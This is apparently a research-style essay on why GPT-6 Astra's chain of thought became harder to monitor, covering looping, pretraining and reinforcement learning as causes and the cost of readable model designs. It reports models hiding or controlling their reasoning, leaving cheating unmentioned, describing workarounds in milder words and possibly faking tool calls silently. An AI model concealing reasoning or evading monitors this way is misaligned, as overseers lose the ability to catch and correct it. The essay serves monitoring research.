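With 50 sentences, the three scores correspond to breaking the instruction in about 1.0% of sentences for Astra, 3.6% for Sol and 7.8% for GPT-5.5. On this view, the rate of slips fell by a factor of about two between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and by nearly four between Sol and Astra. Control was already improving before Astra, but the latest step was larger. (Real failures are less random than this. OpenAI shows a case in which GPT-5.5 used much of its reasoning to discuss whether to obey, and then reasoned normally.)

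OpenAI's examples show how different the models' reasoning can look. In one, the models had to solve a physics problem while alternating uppercase and lowercase letters. Sol mostly used symbols, apparently to avoid letters, while Astra wrote out the whole solution in alternating case. In another, the models had to identify an official from a nickname without thinking about the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

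Astra could answer the nickname question from memory, so it could write anything in its chain of thought. This suggests a link between a model's control over its chain of thought and its no-CoT capability, the ability to solve a problem without writing any reasoning. A model that needs to write less to reach an answer is freer to write something else. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, reported that control and no-CoT capability had risen together across several generations of the company's models.

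But control doesn't depend only on how capable a model is. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is older than Astra, had stronger control than all the current models in a comparison from October 2026. Even the weaker Gemini models generally had more control than OpenAI's. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

### What would each explanation predict?

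If looping was the main cause, Astra should be especially good at silent work that takes many steps in a row. It should also do more silent work than an unlooped model that predicts text equally well, and it should lose some of this ability when it runs fewer loops. Astra's perfect score on chains of lookups fits the first prediction. It is less clear why looping would help a model alternate its capital letters. The extra passes might help it solve a problem while managing the format, but a much older design could have had that ability too.

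Better pretraining makes models better at predicting text, which should also make them better at working out answers without writing down the steps, whether or not they loop. Much of the text they learn from gives results without showing the working. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =" in such a text, a model has to compute 408 in a single pass.

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) doubts that looping is connected to hidden reasoning in Astra's case. He argues that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and goes back over its work less often, so it needs to write out less of its reasoning. A Chinese version of the article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, gives an example from the previous generation, in which GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, yet nobody concluded that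 Sol was less interpretable.

Efficient reasoning explains the shorter chains well, but it doesn't make them harmless. Longer chains are usually easier to monitor, so Sol may be harder to monitor than Luna, even if nobody complained. Efficient reasoning also doesn't explain why, in two kinds of test, Astra was still harder to monitor than Sol when it wrote as much.

If reinforcement learning caused the increase in control, later checkpoints of Astra should have more control than earlier ones. Korbak reported this pattern and said that previous models had not shown it. Looping alone does not easily explain this, because the architecture presumably stayed the same during the training run. Looping could still have made it easier for reinforcement learning to teach control.

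Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, suggests that the training of reasoning models may have changed because they now work in more complex settings, where their reasoning mixes with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to separate the output they train from the reasoning they try to leave alone. Pachocki also says that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and that better pretraining makes them much more capable without written reasoning.

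Training on text from other models could have a similar effect to reinforcement learning. If that text contains carefully controlled reasoning, a new model should show more control even before reinforcement learning, and removing the text from its training data should reduce that control. METR (2026) found some evidence that examples can teach this skill. After it fine-tuned open reasoning models on reasoning that followed one set of instructions, their instruction following on CoT-Control increased meaningfully. This shows that a developer could teach control this way, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did so with Astra.

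The remaining possible cause is accidental pressure on the chain of thought. If a grader had read Astra's reasoning and penalized signs of misconduct, Astra should have started leaving out mainly things that looked bad. Models under similar pressure learned not to mention cheating, both in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) and in Google's small training run.

Some of Astra's results fit this pattern. Its longer chains remained less revealing in some cases, including destructive actions, and it described its workarounds in milder words. But Astra also got better at harmless formatting tasks, which a penalty for suspicious thoughts wouldn't teach directly, and its final answers were more open about the patient's opinion. OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on the reasoning, and Redwood Research hopes the system that found the earlier accidents will prevent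 more of them. Indirect pressure through the model's outputs is harder to rule out, and Pachocki's account makes it quite plausible.

### What OpenAI found when it studied the causes

In November 2026, OpenAI published a broader study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, its two proxies for monitorability.

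Lower base-model perplexity and some architecture changes let models do more reasoning without writing it in the chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could both give models more control over what they write there. OpenAI concluded from both sets of results that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

The results qualify Pachocki's statement in September that monitorability was falling "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Monitorability would probably keep falling without such changes, because pretraining keeps improving. But architecture can add to the decline, at least by letting models do more work without writing it out.

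The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict earlier work. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that control increases with model size but falls quickly with more post-training (the training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) and more time to think. In two families of open models, the larger versions had somewhat more control, though the benefit levelled off. The drop with post-training was encouraging at the time because it suggested that training models to reason better also makes their reasoning harder for them to manipulate.

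Length may explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning has often taught models to write longer chains, which are harder to control, so a model could seem to lose control during training just because it writes more. Astra writes less than Sol, so this effect would make it seem to have more control. Length can't explain the gap between 60.9% and 16.1%, though, because OpenAI measured both on chains of similar length. Astra's training must also have differed in some other way, and Pachocki's point about reasoning that mixes with supervised messages is a plausible explanation.

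Both proxies can mislead because they measure what a model can do, not what it usually does. A model that can avoid a word when asked may never try to hide anything. And if a model got into the habit of not mentioning its shortcuts, a monitor could catch less while both scores stayed the same. The system card's tests are more direct, but they cover only the situations OpenAI thought to include. Astra did worse than its predecessor on both proxies and on the direct tests, which makes the overall decline hard to dismiss.

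### How much of the change came from looping?

The best available way to separate the effect of looping from that of pretraining is to check whether Astra can do more without a chain of thought (CoT) than expected from its perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently lead to models with more no-CoT capability. The post also argues that architectural improvements can increase this capability further, citing Astra's reported looping as an example.

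According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 above the trend on another. Astra appears to be on trend in OpenAI's own analysis, but OpenAI included Astra when it fitted the trend line.

Including the new model when fitting the trend can make a large difference, because a point at the end of a line pulls the line towards itself. Suppose perplexity improves in equal steps across five models, which score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7. A line through the first four predicts a score of 4 for the fifth, which is therefore 3 points above the trend. A line fitted to all five predicts 5.8, so the fifth model appears to be only 1.2 points above the trend. A test of whether a new design breaks a trend should therefore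 fit the trend without it.

Better pretraining probably doesn't explain all of Astra's silent ability. The outside estimate in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* was also well above the earlier pattern. Looping is an obvious candidate for the rest, particularly since existing research links greater depth to longer silent tasks. But the excess includes everything that perplexity doesn't capture. For example, Astra may have seen some of the test questions during training, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to use each pass better. The distance of 6.6 standard deviations is also relative to the scatter of the earlier models, so even a modest improvement could produce it if those models lay very close to the line.

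Looping could also have helped Astra reach a lower perplexity, in which case some of the improvement that appears to come from pretraining in this comparison came from the architecture. But training an unlooped model on more data could also cause that part of the loss in monitorability.

OpenAI could settle much of this by comparing Astra's reasoning with that of an equally capable model without loops. Comparing a pair of smaller models first would be cheaper, though the effect might change with scale.

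The case therefore moderately supports the claim that an architecture chosen for efficiency increased what a frontier model can do silently. It gives much weaker support to the claim that this architecture caused most of the loss of monitorability. Looping may explain some of the shorter chains, but so may general improvement, and the rise in control during reinforcement learning suggests that training caused it. The pursuit of efficiency may still have contributed in other ways. Developers call pretraining efficient when it achieves lower perplexity for the same budget, and OpenAI's results suggest that lower perplexity makes silent reasoning easier whichever design achieves it.

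### Could OpenAI simply add more loops?

Several researchers worried more about later models than about Astra. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research pointed out that OpenAI could greatly increase the recurrence if it chose to. According to Kahn, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond some limit unless it has another way to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

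A developer can add loops without adding any stored weights. If a model has $L$ layers and runs a share $s$ of them $R$ times, the activations pass through

$$(1-s)L+sRL$$

layers for each token. The table shows this for a hypothetical model with 60 layers that loops half of them. The last column shows how short the model's text would have to become for the total arithmetic to stay the same as without loops.

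| Runs of the looped half | Layers per token | Text length at equal arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no looping) | 60 | 100% |
| 2 | 90 | 67% |
| 4 | 150 | 40% |
| 8 | 270 | 22% |
| 32 | 990 | 6% |

With two runs, the model would use less arithmetic overall if it wrote less than two thirds as much text. A modest improvement in its ability to reason without writing might be enough to achieve that. With 32 runs, it would have to cut 94% of its text. A developer might still accept the extra arithmetic in return for better answers, but so far the benefits of looping have levelled off after a few runs, and training has become unstable with more. Efficiency alone therefore gives developers a reason to use a few runs, but little reason for now to go much further.

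This restraint depends on the current state of research. If someone finds a way to make many loops stable and useful, a company could go from two runs to 32 in its next model, and this hypothetical model would be 16.5 times as deep as its unlooped version. That is far less than the thousandfold increase from replacing 1,000 written steps with activations. But one safety researcher guesses that an agent 10 to 20 times as deep as GPT-4 might be able to work out a robust way to fake its tool calls without writing the plan down, and an increase of 16.5 times falls within that range. Outsiders could also easily miss a change of this size, because the model would still write fluent English and have the same number of weights.

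## What does a more readable model cost in capability?

A developer that wanted to avoid a decline like Astra's could choose a design whose internals are easier to read, or keep its models writing out more of their reasoning. Either choice might make the models weaker or more expensive to run, though some researchers deny that readable models have to be worse. Some attempts to build readable networks sacrificed almost no capability, while others needed as much as a thousand times the compute, and the results with the smallest sacrifices are also the most doubtful. Keeping written reasoning readable seems to have smaller drawbacks so far, mainly that models write longer text.

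### Do readable models have to be weaker?

Machine-learning researchers call a model a black box if people can't follow how it reaches its predictions. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use models that are themselves understandable instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. Her examples came from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. The paper predicts that black boxes would rarely meet this standard.

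The argument works best for structured data, where each column of a table already has a clear meaning. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month. A simple model might give one point for each emergency admission in the past year, one for being over 75 and one for living alone, and flag anyone with two points or more. A doctor can check this by hand. A large network might find subtler patterns in the same columns, but these often improve the predictions only a little, because a few columns hold most of the useful information and much of the rest is chance.

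Text has no such columns. The token "bank" means little until the model has determined whether the passage is about money or rivers, and most of what a language model does is build useful features like this one. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can write software. Language models would easily pass Rudin's test, because no interpretable model comes close to their accuracy.

Rudin's distinction between explaining a black box and building a readable model still matters. An explanation of a language model often relies on a second model that only approximates it, as attribution graphs do. If the network itself were readable, researchers wouldn't have to worry about how the two models differ.

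### Neurons that compete with each other

Anthropic tried to build such a network in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted each feature to have its own neuron instead of sharing several with other features (superposition). They changed the activation function, the small calculation that determines how strongly each neuron fires. Their version multiplies each neuron's value by its share in a softmax, which converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

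$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x).$$

Each neuron's output then depends on the values of the others. If one neuron has the value 4 and three others have 0, the first keeps nearly all of its value. If all four have the value 1, each drops to 0.25. A feature concentrated in one neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. This favors training outcomes in which features have their own neurons.

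In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of the neurons in these models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

At first, the new models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. To close a 50% gap, a developer would have to double the model's size, which doubles the training compute if the amount of text stays the same. If the developer also doubled the text, as is usual for a larger model, training would take four times the compute. Closing a 30% gap would take about 1.4 times the compute with the same text, or about twice the compute if the text grew in proportion to the model.

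Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm, a step that rescales each list of activations to a standard size. Performance recovered, and the neurons they examined stayed just as readable. But they later suspected that the fix had partly undone the original change. If a feature that is spread over many neurons shrinks, the LayerNorm can enlarge it again before the next part of the network uses it. The researchers read the activations before this step, when such features are tiny and easy to miss. Some features had probably become easier to read and others harder. Elhage and colleagues still considered this a net gain, because they could understand more of the network than before.

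The experiment shows how hard it is to establish that making a model more readable doesn't reduce its capability. Performance recovered, but the superposition that the design was supposed to remove may have returned too. The result also depended on what a person could work out in a quick look. The 2026 studies that found most neurons in ordinary language models readable used AI agents and much more data per neuron. They measured readability differently, so their 90% isn't directly comparable with the 35% from 2022. But if they are right, better tools may improve readability more than the new activation function did, with no loss of capability.

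### Setting nearly all the weights to zero

A more drastic approach removes most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few places, which made it hard for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

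To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks where the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else held at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the network badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

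One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the quotation, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the mark the model writes. Together, the circuit's components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher might be able to find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

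Gao and colleagues also tested their understanding of a circuit that handles nested Python lists, where the model must close either one bracket or two. The circuit estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the model should fail on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Because the explanation correctly predicted a new mistake, it is much more convincing than one that only sounds sensible.

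*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model with about 70 million weights.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because chips multiply full blocks of numbers very efficiently but gain little from zeros scattered through a block. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries. If only 100,000 of them are nonzero, a chip that processes the whole matrix does 1,000 times as many multiplications as necessary.

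Better software might reduce the penalty, but Gao and colleagues think this kind of network is unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits covered very simple tasks. Three of the simplest still took a researcher about a day each, and one of those three circuits was only partly clean.

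At any fixed size, models with sparser weights were easier to read but worse at predicting code. This is a direct measurement of the trade-off that Rudin disputed for simpler data. But a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights was both easier to read and better at predicting code, so the trade-off isn't fixed, and a developer can gain some readability by making the model larger.

Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, from 2020, and to look for the same patterns in stronger models. They don't propose to replace frontier models with readable ones. Even a readable model at GPT-3's level would be a large project. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, its training took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations. With the present penalty, a readable equivalent would take between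 $3\times10^{25}$ and $3\times10^{26}$.

The researchers also tried a method that leaves the strong model unchanged. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. A developer could perhaps build a readable companion for one important subject, such as deception, and avoid the penalty for everything else the model does. However, this again relies on a second model that may not match the first.

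### Models built around named concepts

A newer approach makes a model express its predictions through concepts that people have named. The startup Guide Labs released such a model in February 2026. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), users can trace any token the model writes to the parts of the input that influenced it, to concepts people can understand, and to training data. They can also strengthen or suppress a concept while the model is running, without retraining it.

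Guide Labs says that Steerling, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data, which would take two to seven times the training compute at the same model size. This is limited evidence that the readable design sacrifices little or no capability, because "within range" can cover a meaningful gap and the models differ in more than readability. For example, one developer may have chosen better text. Measuring the design's effect on capability would require training an otherwise identical model on the same text without the concepts and comparing the two.

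It is also uncertain how much the concepts explain. A commenter in a forum discussion, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes the model as a text-diffusion model that passes its final activations through a sparse autoencoder before choosing words. Training apparently also pushes the autoencoder's features to match labelled concepts. The commenter worries that the model could learn to display the right labels without using them in its decisions. This is one person's reading of the release, but the concern is reasonable, because training a model on any measure of readability can raise its score without making it more readable.

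Suppressing a concept is a partial test. If removing "legal language" makes a contract read like a chat message, the concept has some effect on the output, but the feature could still carry information that its label doesn't describe. And if the concepts come in only at the end, as the commenter describes, they can show which ideas shaped a sentence but not how earlier layers computed them. For example, a plan that took many steps to compute might appear only as its final topic.

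For a frontier developer, none of the attempts described so far has both a known loss of capability and a well-tested gain in readability. The same is true of readable mixtures of experts, which have done well on chess records and in other small models but have no results at the scale of current products.

### A smaller model that writes more

The term "monitorability tax" is sometimes used for the extra compute or lost capability that a developer accepts to keep a model's written reasoning readable and the model easier to monitor. The tax matters to companies partly because they already depend on this monitoring. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

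Developers can get a more readable model without a new design by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. Guan and colleagues found that such a model can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it uses more compute to answer. This makes sense if the smaller model can do less in each forward pass and so has to write down more of its work.

An invented example shows how the compute adds up. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights answers a question after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. At two operations per weight per token, this takes

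$$2\times10^{11}\times10^{3}=2\times10^{14}$$

operations. A model with 25 billion weights that needs 6,000 tokens for the same answer takes

$$2\times(2.5\times10^{10})\times(6\times10^{3})=3\times10^{14},$$

or 1.5 times as many. If it needed only 4,000 tokens, the two would cost the same. Attention adds to the bill for the longer text, and users have to wait for 6,000 passes instead of 1,000, although each pass is quicker. On the other hand, the smaller model takes less compute to train, and many developers already sell models in several sizes.

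A smaller model can match a larger one that thinks briefly by writing out more reasoning, but it can't match the largest model a company can build when that model already reasons for as long as is useful. The hardest tasks, where this limit applies, probably include many of those whose reasoning people most want to read.

The underlying problem may also get worse as pretraining improves, since lower perplexity tends to come with more silent ability. draganover wants all leading developers to publish how perplexity and silent ability are related in their own models. A developer that wanted to stop the decline might have to stop improving its base models. This would be a different kind of loss because it would compound. If pretraining became three times as efficient each year, a developer that gave up those gains would be behind by a factor of 3 after one year, 9 after two and 27 after three.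 No company is known to have tried this, and one that did could still improve its models through reinforcement learning. But the calculation suggests that keeping reasoning readable could eventually put a developer much further behind than the factor of 1.5 in the example.

### Training for informative reasoning

Developers may be able to avoid part of this by training models to write more informative chains of thought. The obvious method is to reward a model whenever a monitor can predict its behaviour from its reasoning, but the model may then learn to satisfy that particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar instead reward reasoning that makes the model's own output more predictable. Their method uses no monitor during training and doesn't require developers to decide in advance which kinds of misbehaviour to look for.

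The model attempts each question several times. The software then measures how likely each output $o_i$ is after its own chain of thought $z_i$, and how likely it is on average after all $n$ chains written for the same question $x$:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)\right].$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. Suppose a model attempts a programming task twice, planning to repair the program in one chain and to cheat on the tests in the other. If the cheating program has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5, and the term in square brackets is $\log(0.8/0.5)\approx0.47$. If both chains contain only "I'll write the code now", the program is equally likely after either and the reward is 0. Averaged over many attempts, this reward estimates the mutual information between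 reasoning and output, which is how much a reader can learn about the output from the reasoning.

Two additions make the method more robust. The model gets no extra reward for making an already informative chain more informative, so training focuses on the least informative chains. A penalty also discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given chain. Without it, the model could raise its reward with a private code, such as starting a chain with "Okay" before it cheats and "Right" before it doesn't.

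Bakker and Anwar tested whether this could restore the monitorability lost when a model is trained to write less. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion weights, with a length penalty. On the GPQA science questions, this lowered its average monitorability, as scored by another model, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training then recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in text. On the AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss. This fits with Xiong and colleagues' consistent finding that reasoning on harder tasks is less monitorable.

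The accuracy figures show no sign of a tax on capability:

| Version of GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, with monitorability training | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Trained to write less | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Trained to write less, then for monitorability | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The third row is more surprising because cutting the text made the model less monitorable and also lowered its AIME score by 19 points. In this case, the more readable model was also the more capable one, though a better compression method might reduce accuracy less.

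The method does make the chains longer. When Bakker and Anwar applied it to the original model, the average chain on GPQA grew from 71 sentences to 115. On questions of everyday ethics, a smaller model's chains nearly doubled, from 33 sentences to 61. It is unclear what the larger model gained from this. The share of its chains with at least one passage that measurably changed the answer rose from 42% to 46%, which is well within the margin of error.

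The benefits were clearer in two other models. In one, with 7 billion weights, the training made monitors 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate on three tests at predicting from the reasoning whether a response would be harmful. The other, of about the same size, had learned to cheat at programming and hide it. The training cut the share of its programs that involved cheating from 86% to 27%. A monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, but it caught 37%, up from 1.4% before the training.

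The researchers had created most of these problems on purpose, so it is unclear whether the method would help with a decline that arose on its own in a stronger model, as Astra's did. The method also didn't reduce the model's control over its reasoning. Training GPT-OSS-120B to write less had roughly doubled this control after adjusting for length, from 3.2% to 6.1%, and it was 7.0% after the repair with the strongest recovery. A model that writes informative reasoning by default may therefore still be able to write something else.

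*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three other ways to train for monitorability, on models with 4 to 24 billion weights: imitating examples from a teacher model, reinforcement learning with another model as the judge, and distillation on the tokens of the chain of thought. Imitation needs the least computing because the examples are ready before training starts. Reinforcement learning with a judge brings back the risk that Bakker and Anwar tried to avoid. With any of these methods, a developer should test the result with monitors and tasks that were not used in training.

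### How long a delay does a compute penalty cause?

A penalty of 100 times the compute sounds prohibitive, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. One can therefore express a penalty as a delay, the time until better methods have made up for it. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, a penalty of $C$ takes

$$\text{delay in years}=\frac{\log C}{\log g}.$$

If efficiency triples each year, a hundredfold efficiency penalty causes a delay of $\log100/\log3\approx4.2$ years, and a twofold penalty causes a delay of about 7.6 months.

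A common estimate is that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives this figure from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* studied 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists these estimates alongside a guess of about 4 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the three figures come from prices, training runs and an executive's impression.

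Other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale, found faster progress than earlier studies, though its results are broadly consistent with theirs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at several times a year, possibly ten times or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The highest figure, about 60 times a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. This figure tracks the least compute anyone has used to match a capability level that another model had already reached, and it depends partly on the author's own weighting of those levels.

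The choice of rate makes a large difference:

| Compute penalty | Delay at 3× a year | Delay at 10× a year | Delay at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2 months |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

A rate between 3 and 10 times a year seems a reasonable current assumption, which means a hundredfold penalty would cause a delay of two to four years. MIRI's rate describes developers catching up, as a developer with a readable model would be. But developers who are catching up can often learn from the leader's methods and outputs, and one with a very different design might not benefit as much.

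The formula also assumes that the readable design improves as fast as ordinary ones. This is doubtful for weight-sparse models, since much engineering work goes into making chips and software faster at multiplying full blocks of numbers. The assumption is more plausible if Epoch AI is right that most of the progress may come from better data, because a readable model can learn from the same data. The penalty can also change. It grows with model size for softmax linear units, while a better algorithm could greatly reduce the compute needed for sparse training. If a design stops working beyond a certain size, as weight-sparse models may, waiting doesn't help.

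Growing compute budgets shorten the delay. If efficiency triples and a company's compute doubles each year, its effective compute grows sixfold a year, and it makes up a hundredfold penalty in 2.6 years. Rivals' budgets grow as well, so the company would still be 2.6 years behind them.

Finally, the conversion covers only training, but some methods add to the cost of every answer. A model that writes 60% more text is available on the same day as its rival, but its developer has to charge more, accept a lower profit or serve fewer customers for as long as the difference lasts. A weight-sparse model would cost its developer more both to train and to run.

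### The measured costs so far

Removing a few loops would probably reduce capability less than most of the methods below, since loops have brought only small gains at equal compute.

| Method | What becomes readable | Largest scale tested | Measured cost | Is the cost known at frontier scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units | More of the individual neurons | Models large enough to need several chips | Performance of a model 30% to 50% smaller; almost none with a LayerNorm, which may hide other features | No |
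| Weight-sparse transformers | Circuits for simple coding tasks | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | No, but its inventors expect it to remain too high |
| Named concepts (Steerling) | Concepts behind each token, according to the company | 8 billion weights | Unclear without a matched twin | No |
| Smaller model that reasons for longer | Written reasoning | Existing reasoning models | More compute per answer | Varies by task; developers can measure it on their own models |
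| Training for informative reasoning | Written reasoning | 120 billion weights | No clear loss of accuracy; up to about twice as much text | No |
| Forgoing better pretraining | Written reasoning | Untested | Unknown, and likely to grow each year | No |

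## Will competing developers keep readable designs?

A developer that spends more to keep its models readable may lose business to rivals that don't. Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025), in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a coordination problem: everyone might benefit if all developers kept monitorable designs, but each might give them up for fear of falling behind. This fear would be justified if opaque designs became much more efficient than readable ones. That hasn't happened so far, and developers also rely on readable reasoning in their own work. Companies, researchers and governments have proposed several ways to protect readable reasoning, but few of the proposals include a way to check compliance.

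### A game with two developers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies A and B each choose between a readable design and a more efficient opaque one. If both keep readable designs, each earns 10. An opaque design saves its developer 1 in computing costs, and if the other company's design is still readable, it also takes 3 in business from that company. But an opaque model may do something seriously harmful that nobody notices in time. For each opaque design, the expected loss from this is 8, of which 2 falls on its developer, 2 on the other company (for example, through a backlash against the whole industry) and 4 on everyone else.

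If only A goes opaque, A earns $10+1+3-2=12$ and B earns $10-3-2=5$. If both do, neither wins business from the other, and each earns $10+1-2-2=7$. The table gives A's earnings first:

| | B stays readable | B goes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| A goes opaque | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

Company A earns 2 more by choosing an opaque design, whatever company B does (12 instead of 10 if B's design is readable, or 7 instead of 5 if it is opaque). B has the same incentive, so both choose opaque designs and earn 7 each, when they could have earned 10 each with readable ones. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public also loses 8, which neither company's earnings include.

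A company gains from going opaque whenever

$$e+s>h,$$

where $e$ is the saving in computing, $s$ is the business it wins or avoids losing, and $h$ is the part of the harm that it bears itself. The outcome can therefore change without any change in the total harm, if more of that harm reaches the company that causes it.

### Which payoffs make restraint stable?

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each company still earns 10 if both stay readable.

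| Change to the game | Opaque, rival readable | Readable, rival opaque | Both opaque | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | 7 | Both opaque |
| A company that goes opaque alone loses 3 in reputation | 9 | 5 | 7 | Both readable or both opaque |
| Any opaque company loses 3 because its own staff need readable models | 9 | 5 | 4 | Both readable |
| Any opaque company has to pay for the harm to the public | 8 | 5 | 3 | Both readable |

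If a company's reputation suffers only when it abandons readable designs while its rival keeps them, there are two stable outcomes: both companies keep readable designs, or both switch to opaque ones. Neither wants to be the first to switch or the last to keep a readable design, so each company's choice depends on what it believes about the other. A company will keep its designs readable whatever its rival does if readability is valuable enough to the company itself, or if it has to pay for the damage it causes.

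Restraint can also last in the original game if the companies keep releasing models and watch each other. Suppose each stays readable until it discovers that the other has gone opaque, and then goes opaque for good. A company that breaks ranks earns 12 per release until its rival notices, and 7 afterwards. If it values each release at $\delta$ times the one before, and the rival takes $k$ releases to notice, staying readable is at least as good when

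$$12(1-\delta^k)+7\delta^k\le 10,\quad\text{or}\quad \delta^k\ge 0.4.$$

$\delta$ has to be at least 0.4 if the rival notices after one release, and about 0.8 if it takes four. Secret architectures therefore make restraint harder to sustain. Restraint is also harder if a company believes one breakthrough will decide the race, because it then cares little about later releases.

An agreement between companies also has to leave them better off. If the opaque design saved 5 in computing instead of 1, each company would earn 11 when both were opaque, and neither would want an agreement. Society would still lose, because the companies' combined gain of 2 is smaller than the public's loss of 8. Only an outside rule could then keep the designs readable.

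Delaney and colleagues match the remedy to the size of the monitorability tax. If the tax is low, voluntary commitments may be enough. If it is higher, governments may have to require monitorable reasoning or buy only models that have it. They may also need an international agreement if companies could move their research abroad. A companion post, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, reports an informal survey of technical AI safety researchers. Their median guess was that reasoning in activations would be 10 times as efficient by the time AI reaches human level, though the answers varied hugely. The post suggests that coordination might fail if the penalty for staying readable exceeds about 3 times. That threshold is also a guess, and researchers have measured much smaller gains from loops and other hidden channels at equal compute.

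### What a developer would lose by going opaque

The simple game may understate $h$, because readable reasoning is useful to the company that has it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* lists debugging as one use, and Korbak and colleagues give a commercially important example. A model can fail a test because the testing software is faulty, or pass because it has memorized the answer, and its reasoning often reveals the cause. A company that can't identify the cause may spend months improving the wrong thing.

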